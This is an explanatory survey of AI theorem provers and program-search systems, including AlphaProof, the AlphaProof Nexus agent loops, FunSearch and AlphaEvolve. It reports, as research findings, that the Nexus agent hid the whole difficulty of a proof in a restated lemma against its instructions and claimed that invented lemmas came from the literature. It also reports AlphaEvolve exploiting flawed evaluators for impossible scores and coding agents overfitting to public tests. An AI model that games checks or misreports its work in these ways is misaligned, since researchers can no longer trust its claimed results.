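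Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. They trained it on roughly 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. To expand the training set, they had the model translate problems for which they already had an expert's version. A weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each translation was equivalent to the expert's version, and if it succeeded, the translation became a new training example. This produced about 70,000 examples.

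The finished translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems, and 33% of the combinatorics problems (those about counting and arrangements). The team made several translations of each problem to improve the chance that at least one was right, which turned a million problems into 80 million statements. The whole process took about 100,000 TPU-days, more computing than the main training of the prover. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

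### The proof network and its reward

AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It reads the current proof state, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. It first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 Mathlib examples, each pairing a proof state with the tactic that a human author used next.

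In the reinforcement learning that followed, each tactic the system applied earned a reward of −1. A straight-line proof of seven tactics therefore had a return, or total reward, of −7. Because the system tried to maximise the return, training favoured short proofs.

Some tactics, such as `constructor`, split a goal into several, all of which must then be proved. Adding up the rewards from every branch would be the obvious choice, but AlphaProof counts only the worst branch:

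return after a split = the lowest return among the separate goals

Suppose one tactic splits a theorem into goals that need 3 and 8 further tactics, and another splits it into goals that need 5 and 6. Each proof has 12 tactics. Under AlphaProof's rule, the uneven split has a return of −1 − 8 = −9, and the even one has −1 − 6 = −7. The rule therefore rewards dividing a hard theorem into parts of similar difficulty.

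AlphaProof is not rewarded for readability, but a few of its proofs are elegant anyway. Hubert and colleagues reproduce its two-tactic proof of problem 2 from the 2020 IMO, where the task is to show that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)·*aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ* < 1 when *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1. One tactic applies the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, which gives *aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ* ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The other finishes the proof with an automatic procedure for polynomial inequalities. Other AlphaProof proofs are dense and almost impossible to follow, with real variables given names like `and`.

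### Searching over tactics

The network guides a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. Each node of the tree is a proof state, and each branch is a tactic. The search repeatedly moves down the tree to an unexplored state, gets new tactics from the network, runs them in Lean, and updates the estimates along the path it took. It discards tactics that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state.

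At each state *s*, the search picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · *π*(*a* | *s*)^(1/*τ*) · √*N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)

*Q* estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. If the estimated number of steps is *k*, then *Q* = 0.99^(*k* − 1), which is 1 for one step and about 0.90 for eleven. *π* is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried the tactic, and *N*(*s*) counts the attempts on all tactics from that state. *c* sets how strongly the search favours exploration. The last term shrinks as a tactic accumulates visits, which shifts the search towards tactics it has tried less.

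DeepMind set *τ* to 200, which makes the exponent tiny. A tactic that the network gives a probability of 0.1% has a weight of about 0.97, compared with 1 for a tactic with a probability of 100%. The network therefore influences the search mainly through its estimates of the remaining steps and the tactics it generates. It generates six at a time, and more for states that the search visits often.

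When a goal splits into parts, the search uses 1 − *Q* in place of *Q*, so it tries the part that looks hardest first. If that part is unprovable, time spent on the others is wasted. While the search works on one goal, the system temporarily marks the others as proved. Lean checks the assembled proof again at the end, and a separate command confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

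### Learning from proofs and disproofs

During the main training, a scheduler assigns problems and randomly chooses whether the system should try to prove each statement or disprove it by proving its negation. The scheduler favours problems that the system has not yet tried or solves only some of the time. Each problem starts with a limit of 250 search steps, which the scheduler raises by 17% after every failure, up to 16,000.

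The network learns from successful proofs and disproofs. Failed attempts affect the scheduler's choices but not the network, because a search that runs out of time does not show which of its steps were bad. About 10% of each training batch still comes from Mathlib.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days. It improved the system enough that the final network could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not match that rate even with far more steps. In the range DeepMind tested, extra search did not make up for less training.

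### Learning on variants of one hard problem

If search fails, AlphaProof can train again on the problem it is stuck on, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements, and a program adds others by systematically changing the hypotheses or the goal. Promising variants are used to generate more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are several hundred thousand. A copy of the network then trains as before, but on these variants and the original problem, and stops when it has proved the original.

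Nobody has to check whether the variants are true or relevant. A proof or disproof that Lean accepts settles whether a variant is true, and irrelevant variants only waste computing time.

DeepMind tested the method on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and 189 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. The computing figures are averages per problem and exclude the original training.

| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
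|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of test-time learning | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of test-time learning | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Exact checking made it possible to turn computing into correct proofs, but the gains required a lot of computing. Increasing the budget per problem a thousandfold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, raised the solve rate by about 15 percentage points on the IMO problems and 17 on the Putnam problems. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 IMO problems used 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training.

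The results also varied by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% of those in algebra, but only 20% of those in combinatorics. Lean checks proofs in all three subjects equally exactly, so an exact checker is not enough for good performance. One possible reason for the gap is that the translator was much worse at combinatorics, which would have left AlphaProof with fewer sensible problems to practise on. Another is that combinatorics proofs are harder to find by searching over small steps. These experiments do not show which explanation is right.

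Nor do they measure what Lean contributed, since every version had it.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's settings before the organisers released the problems in July 2024. Experts then wrote the formal statements by hand. Problem 5, in combinatorics, was so awkward to state that they had not finished it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator formalised problems 1, 2 and 6, but the official attempt used the experts' versions.

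AlphaProof solved those three problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, including problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, in geometry. Neither system solved problem 3 or problem 5, both in combinatorics. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each solution the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. That score was at the top of the silver-medal range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won.

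Students at the contest have two sessions of four and a half hours, but AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time learning for each problem it solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

AlphaProof also used a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to propose answers. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that…", and a formal statement has to include the answer before anyone can prove it. Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each such problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. For the problems it solved, the right answer was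 among the candidates, and the proof confirmed it. Since a wrong answer could not be proved, Gemini could be used to generate varied candidates instead of accurate ones.

### Provers before and after AlphaProof

Researchers were training language models on formal proofs before AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof. In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI introduced GPT-f, which learned from human-written formal proofs to suggest the next step. A later version also trained on those of its own proofs that the checker accepted, a method called expert iteration. It solved 36.6% of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems. HyperTree Proof Search, which added a tree search that handles goals that split into subgoals, reached 41.0% in 2022. AlphaProof combined these ideas with far more problems and computing.

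In 2025, several groups released open-weight provers, which anyone can download and run. Most write a whole proof as text instead of searching for it one tactic at a time. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mix ordinary mathematical explanation with Lean code, and DeepSeek's model also uses reinforcement learning to break a theorem into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover-V2 added self-correction, in which the model revises a proof that Lean has rejected.

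Hubert and colleagues report that Kimina-Prover solved 80.7% of miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% and AlphaProof solved 99.6%. The comparison is rough, because AlphaProof used a corrected version of the benchmark. Strong provers had become hard to tell apart on high-school problems like these, but the gap was far wider on the Putnam problems, where the two open models solved 1.6% and 5.3% and AlphaProof solved 56.1%. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a leaderboard for the full collection of more than 600 Putnam problems, lists 86 solved by Goedel-Prover-V2 and 47 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

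ByteDance's Seed-Prover did much better than the open models. In July 2025, *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported proofs of 121 of 155 past IMO problems, though combinatorics remained its weak point too. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) explains that a prover that works tactic by tactic calls Lean constantly, while one that writes whole proofs gets no feedback until the end. Seed-Prover 1.5 changed how often the model calls Lean by working lemma by lemma. One model turns a prose proof into a Lean outline, and an agent then proves the pieces and can build on each one it has proved.

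All these scores are now out of date. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, averaging about 74 dollars and six hours per problem. Its proofs used about 18 lemmas on average. More general AI agents can now call AlphaProof as a tool when they need a Lean proof.

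## Searching with a general model and Lean in a loop

AlphaProof needed long training on formal statements to learn to prove theorems in Lean. By 2026, general language models wrote Lean well enough that developers could skip this training and put the model in a loop with the compiler. The model revises a file until the proof is complete or the budget runs out.

### Planning in prose, proving in Lean

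In 2025, several strong systems still split the work between two kinds of model. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports that general models could solve about 83% of the Putnam problems in prose but struggled to write complete Lean proofs. The best public models trained on Lean wrote good short proofs but solved only 13% of the problems.

The system Hilbert has Gemini 2.5 Pro write a prose proof and turn it into a Lean outline in which every intermediate claim ends in `sorry`. Lean checks that the claims together imply the theorem. A specialised prover then makes up to four attempts to prove each claim. If it fails, Gemini judges whether the claim is true and tries to write a short proof itself. If that fails too, the system breaks the claim into smaller ones and repeats the process. Hilbert solved 70% of the Putnam problems. It also solved 99.2% of miniF2F, where the same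 specialised prover solved about 75% with four attempts and no planning, though Hilbert used far more computing.

*Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, describes a similar division. One model writes a prose proof, breaks it into short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. Another, with more than 200 billion parameters, searches for the proofs tactic by tactic, much as AlphaProof does. If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks which lemmas were proved, and the first model revises the list. Aristotle solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of its prose drafts treated a sequence that decreases at some point as one that keeps decreasing, and the system corrected the error while formalising the argument.

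### The basic loop in AlphaProof Nexus

The simplest agent in AlphaProof Nexus runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a series of conversations, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call episodes, with no separate planning stage or specialised prover. Within an episode, the model reasons in prose, edits the file with a search-and-replace tool, and gets Lean's response after every edit. At the end, a program called SafeVerify validates the file.

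If a `sorry` remains, the model writes what it has learned into the file as a comment. The next episode starts from that file, without the earlier conversation. If the check fails, the agent returns to the previous version. Several copies of the loop can run in parallel without sharing anything, and the first to find a proof stops the others. To encourage persistence, the prompt includes the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

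The team also built three larger agents. One can send unfinished goals to AlphaProof, which runs a short tree search and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Proofs go straight into the file, and a disproof shows the model that its plan depends on a false lemma. Another uses evolutionary search, in which ten copies of the loop share a collection of unfinished proofs, or sketches, and build on the most promising. The third, the full agent, combines AlphaProof with evolutionary search.

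### Ranking unfinished proofs

Evolutionary search needs a way to tell which candidates are promising. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that inspired this part of the design, searches for programs and gets a numerical score for each one, but Lean provides no such score for an unfinished proof.

The agent instead uses a learned grader, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank seven sketches at a time. Its instructions put the most weight on whether the strategy could extend to the whole theorem, then on the quality of the gaps, and then on the logic. A gap may contain a routine calculation but not the central idea of the proof. A sketch with routine gaps should rank above one that has no gaps but follows a dead-end strategy.

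A statistical model turns these rankings into scores. It assumes that each sketch has a hidden strength λ, and that a sketch of strength λ₁ beats one of strength λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). After estimating the strengths from the rankings so far, it converts them to the Elo scale used in chess:

Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ

A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, so the stronger sketch should win about ten comparisons out of eleven.

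The agent considers the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and chooses among them with a formula like the one AlphaProof uses for tactics. It picks the sketch with the largest value of

*q* + 0.2 · √*V* / (*v* + 1)

Here *q* is the rating rescaled from 0 to 1, *v* is how often the agent has picked that sketch, and *V* is the total number of picks across all 64. After 100 picks, an untried sketch with the lowest rating scores 2, while the top-rated sketch scores 1.2 if the agent has picked it nine times. The prompt for the next episode includes the chosen sketch, feedback from two others, and sometimes a random instruction, such as to try a completely new approach.

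A numerical score does not guarantee progress either. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports an evolutionary search for a better bound on the Korenblum constant, from complex analysis, with Lean certifying each value. Of 103 programs, 88 certified the starting value of 0.3554 again and 15 failed. Claude Opus 4.7 made only cosmetic changes and never attempted a different proof structure, so there was no improvement to select. The model couldn't use tools in this run, so it is a weak test of evolutionary search in general.

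### Erdős problem 125

Let *A* be the set of whole numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9. Let *B* be the corresponding set in base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The problem, open since 1996, is whether the sums *a* + *b*, with *a* from *A* and *b* from *B*, have positive lower density. The Lean file leaves the answer blank, so the agent has to fill in true or false and prove its answer.

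In an example from Tsoukalas and colleagues, the model chose "false" after five minutes of reasoning and wrote a plan with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them, which bounded the sizes of the sets, in ten minutes. The fourth stated that the sums have lower density zero, which was the full problem to be solved. The model flagged this lemma as too large and split it up. One new lemma stated that some power of 3 is close to some power of 4, and another that the sums leave gaps at such scales. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

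The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 illustrate the idea. Split *a* into its last five base-3 digits and the rest, and *b* into its last four base-4 digits and the rest. The last digits of *a* contribute at most 121 (11111 in base 3), and those of *b* at most 85 (1111 in base 4). If *a*′ and *b*′ are the numbers formed by the remaining digits, these contribute

243*a*′ + 256*b*′ = 243(*a*′ + *b*′) + 13*b*′

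If the powers were exactly equal, the 13*b*′ would disappear, and every sum would lie at most 121 + 85 = 206 above a multiple of 243, so none of the last 36 numbers in each block of 243 would be a sum. Also, *a*′ belongs to *A* and *b*′ to *B*, so *a*′ + *b*′ is itself one of the sums, and only some blocks could contain sums.

For powers that are close enough, the proof shows that

share of sums up to *MN* ≤ 0.99 × share of sums up to *N*

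where *M* is the smaller power. As *N* grows, so does the possible error from *b*′, and the argument needs a closer pair of powers. Suitable pairs always exist because log 4 / log 3 is irrational. Applying the step *r* times multiplies the share by at most 0.99ʳ, which approaches zero, so the lower density is zero. The upper density may still be positive.

### What the full agent solved

The 353 Erdős problems were all those with Lean statements available at the time, and the full agent could run up to 3,000 episodes on each. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 problems it failed to solve.

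The nine Erdős results vary in importance. Both solved parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years, although a small change to a construction in the original paper was enough to answer them. Two of the nine results solve variants of the numbered problems, and someone other than Erdős posed one of these variants.

A user can also mark part of the statement as editable. For a question in convex optimisation, the team let the agent choose an algorithm's step-size schedule. The agent found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, which improved on the known bound.

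The team examined the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of the unsolved problems. In many of them, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. In simplified form, such a file looks like this:

```lean
theorem key_lemma : Conjecture := by sorry

theorem target : Conjecture := key_lemma
```

The file compiles, but the agent has proved nothing. It did this despite explicit instructions not to. In other sketches, the agent left lemmas unproved and claimed they were established results in the literature, but the team found that it had invented them. A reader could miss either fault in a long prose proof, but Lean reports every remaining `sorry`. The model that ranked the sketches was less reliable. Although it was instructed to penalise gaps that contained the central idea, it rated these sketches highest, perhaps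 because the alternatives were no better.

### Which parts of the agent mattered

The basic loop also solved all nine problems, but it solved some more reliably than others. For three of the problems, the table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with each of the four agents. Each percentage comes from ten attempts, and each attempt used ten copies of the loop.

| Agent | Problem 125 | Problem 138 | Problem 152 |
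|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Loop with AlphaProof | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Loop with evolutionary search | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Full agent | 50% | 100% | 10% |

The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler loops on problems 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient on the others. On problem 152, it did much worse than the basic loop. With so few attempts, some of these differences may be due to chance, but they are not evidence that the full agent's extra components help in general.

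Problem 138 also shows that a short proof can be expensive to find. *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to *N* in red and blue contains *k* equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The agent proved that *W*(*k* + 1) is at least *W*(*k*) + *k*. The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers below *W*(*k*) in which no *k* equally spaced numbers have the same colour. It then adds *k* more numbers one at a time, choosing for each a colour that avoids *k* + 1 equally spaced numbers of the same colour. This could fail at a number *n* only if colouring it red would extend a red sequence with spacing *r* to *k* + 1 numbers, and colouring it blue would do the same to a blue sequence with spacing *s*. But *n* − *rs* would then belong to both sequences and so be both red and blue, which is impossible.

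Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller model made far more difference than removing the extra machinery. Loops with Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved none of the nine problems, even when Flash had AlphaProof's help. AlphaProof alone also solved none, with about 64 hours on a Google AI chip for each problem. All these systems had the same exact checker, so the strength of the general model was decisive.

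The sample contained only problems the full agent had solved, so the basic loop could match the full agent's total but not beat it. The team did not run the basic loop on the other 344 problems, where it might have solved some that the full agent missed.

### Later loops and what they need

The 492 integer-sequence conjectures that the full agent also attempted provide a test without this selection. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran general models on all of them in a simple loop with a command line and a text editor, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, compared with 44 for the full Nexus agent. The average cost per solution was about $10 for both.

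Part of the gain may come from the model, which was about three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some may also come from faulty statements, since people reviewed the 44 Nexus results but Adamczewski did not check the formalisations again. In his experiments on a random subset of 100 conjectures, a more elaborate agent that could delegate to subagents did no better than the simple loop. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't help either. The solve rate did rise with budget, by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

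*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed. Its loop, developed at Meta, adds tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of a proof. After a failed submission, a second model call condenses the transcript into lessons for the next round. Moalla and colleagues tested the loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the nine Erdős problems. On average, 69% of attempts succeeded, compared with 72% for the full Nexus agent and 36% for a single copy of Nexus's basic loop. Each h1 attempt uses one agent, while a full Nexus attempt uses ten.

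On the five problems other than 125, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, at an average cost of $121 per successful search, compared with 76% and $317 for the full agent. On problem 125, all 16 h1 attempts ended because Lean timed out.

The details of the loop also matter. Moalla and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems. It solved 69 in h1, 49 in h1 without the search and testing tools, and 18 in AxProverBase, another simple loop. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, before Lean checked any of the mathematics.

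The number of turns between summaries of the model's history also affected the results. The model solved 50 of the 100 problems when h1 summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized every ten turns, and 60 when it summarized every 200. The loop also has to keep the model making progress. On one algebra problem, the coding agent Claude Code resubmitted an unchanged file 170 times, while h1, using the same model, edited the file after each of 17 failures and then found a proof.

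A more structured design still does better occasionally. Across 707 benchmark problems, the team found two that a specialised system solved but h1, using the same model, did not. One was Erdős 125, and the other was a theorem in group theory that an agent called MerLean proved by dividing it into 32 parts. Eleven h1 attempts at the theorem with the same model failed, costing $6,000 in total. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later proved it in h1 without a prescribed plan.

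## Searching for programs against a scoring function

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but in many open problems the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the largest set with some property or the tightest packing of circles. A short program can score each candidate, and the scores can guide the search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that works this way. A language model writes variants of a program, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the model builds further variants from the best. The model is not trained during the search.

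### FunSearch and the cap set problem

One of the problems FunSearch tackles is finding the largest cap set for a given *n*. A cap set is a collection of strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to zero in every position, where multiples of 3 count as zero. With two digits, {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set of size 4. Adding 02 would break the rule, because 00 + 01 + 02 = 03, which counts as 00. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to *n* = 6.

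The user writes the evaluator and a skeleton, the part of the program that stays fixed. In simplified form, the file looks like this:

```python
def priority(v):              # the model rewrites this function
    return 0

def solve(n):
    cap = []
    for v in sorted(all_strings(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if fits(v, cap):      # no three members add up to zero
            cap.append(v)
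    return cap

def evaluate(n):
    return len(solve(n))
```

The skeleton takes the strings in order of priority and keeps each one that fits. At first all the strings have the same priority, so it takes them in numerical order and keeps exactly those that contain no 2. For strings of eight digits, the starting score is therefore 2⁸ = 256.

Checking a finished set takes little computation and is exact, because it uses only whole numbers. Any two strings determine the third that would make the sum zero, so a set of 512 strings needs one lookup per pair, or 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 lookups.

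FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one of several separate populations, called islands, and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the lower-scoring one first, and adds an empty `priority_v2` for the language model to complete.
3. The evaluator runs the new program, and FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set.
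4. Otherwise, the program joins the same island with its score.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks group *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with probability

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* sets how strongly it favours high scores. If *T* were 10, a group scoring 500 would be e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one scoring 480. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. Nobody knows the maximum possible score, so the score can't show when to stop. The user can take the best program so far at any time.

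FunSearch used about a million samples from a fast model to find a cap set of 512 eight-digit strings, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

People can also learn from the winning programs. In a related search, the team noticed that a program treated certain groups of positions symmetrically and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. This helped raise the lower bound on the rate at which cap sets grow with *n* from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756.

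### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) is the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch rewrote one Python function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands of samples, because it uses stronger models and gives them more information. The prompt contains earlier programs, their scores and any advice from the user, and the model outputs search-and-replace edits. Evaluating one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run quicker tests first and drop weak candidates.

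In most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, the evolving program searches for an object rather than building it directly. The program receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and nobody had improved on that in this setting for 56 years. The evaluator rounded each entry of a candidate algorithm to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so an approximate solution would not pass.

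The evaluator can be approximate. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using a simulator to score candidates. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a misleading score could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine.

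### What a score offers and what it certifies

A graded score shows which of two imperfect candidates is better, while a proof checker rejects both. For this reason, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. AlphaProof Nexus later used its learned grader to supply the missing score.

A score can guide a search better if it shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The record in 11 dimensions was 592. If the evaluator only counted the balls in valid arrangements, almost every attempt at 593 would fail and score equally badly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of balls and scored the overlaps. Two balls of radius 1 whose centres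 are a distance *d* < 2 apart incur a penalty of 2 − *d*, and a total of zero means that the arrangement is valid. Moving two centres from 1.9 to 1.95 apart halves their penalty, so even small improvements change the score. AlphaEvolve reached 593 balls using this score.

That arrangement proves that the kissing number is at least 593, but not that 594 is impossible. AI agents have since reached 604, and Georgiev and colleagues list an upper bound of 868. A record can also stand for a long time without being proved optimal. In five dimensions, the best known arrangement has 40 balls and the upper bound is 44, and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) confirms that the exact value is still unknown. Proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement. Lean can check such an argument, but scoring arrangements one at a time can't replace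 it.

The two kinds of checker can work together when the goal is a construction for infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that build Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite number systems based on primes. They scored each program on many primes, which does not prove that the construction works for all of them. In three dimensions, Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

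### A trial on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, among them the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including the Kakeya problem. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. In the earlier trial by Novikov and colleagues, on more than 50 problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Many of the matched constructions may already be optimal.

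The improvements varied in size. On an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. On a problem about autocorrelation, which measures how a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, it first raised a lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. In a longer run, AlphaEvolve also arrived at gradient-based methods and raised the bound to 0.961.

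Expert advice made a large difference. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the team gave it code for a known construction. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but writing a good objective can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

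AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in the evaluators. On the first problem the team tried, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions for which the estimate was badly wrong, and got impossibly high scores. Other evaluators tested a condition such as positivity at only a finite number of points, so a function could pass even if it was negative between them. Some relied on cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

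One remedy is to allow only candidates that the evaluator can measure exactly. For the autocorrelation problems, the team used step functions with steps of equal width. The autocorrelation of such a function consists of straight segments, so its maximum occurs where two segments meet, and the evaluator needs to check only those points.

Rounding causes a related problem in the kissing number search. Computers store most decimals approximately, so the total overlap rarely comes out at exactly zero. Once it is below about 10⁻²⁰, mathematicians can prove that a valid arrangement exists nearby. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which came from the team's public platform, EinsteinArena, where AI agents share solutions and compete to improve them. One agent cut the overlap score for 594 balls from about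 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ and found that most of the inner products between the balls' positions were almost whole numbers. It rounded them to get an arrangement that the verifier could check exactly. Further work of this kind led to an arrangement of 604 balls. By May 2026, agents on the platform had improved on the best earlier scores for 11 of its 15 problems, although several of the gains were tiny.

### Sampling programs and filtering them with tests

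A test suite can serve as a simple filter, without evolution. For each programming contest problem, DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, and discarded those that failed, which were more than 99% of the total, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). Thousands could still remain, so it grouped them and chose a few to submit. The contest then used hidden tests to check whether the submissions were correct. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% in contests with more than 5,000 participants, according to *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022).

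Newer systems feed scores back into the search, which can overfit the program to the tests. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that four evolutionary systems had written for contests with graded scores and rescored them on private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

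### Evolution compared with simpler search

Open-source successors to AlphaEvolve include ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve, and *CodeEvolve* (2025). Using CodeEvolve, three different language models each beat AlphaEvolve's reported score for packing 32 circles into a square. It is less clear how much the evolutionary search contributes to such results.

When Novikov and colleagues removed evolution from AlphaEvolve, so that the model always started from the initial program, the results on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers were much worse. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple alternatives on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless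 of score. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows results for four of the nine problems, and higher scores are better on all four.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
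| Avoiding small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of the differences may be luck. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the kissing number may come from a bigger budget or more expert advice. Both simple methods also used the evaluator to pick their best result, so these results cast doubt on the value of evolution, not of the evaluator.

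Changing the objective mattered more than changing the search method. On a problem from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, every method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the first.

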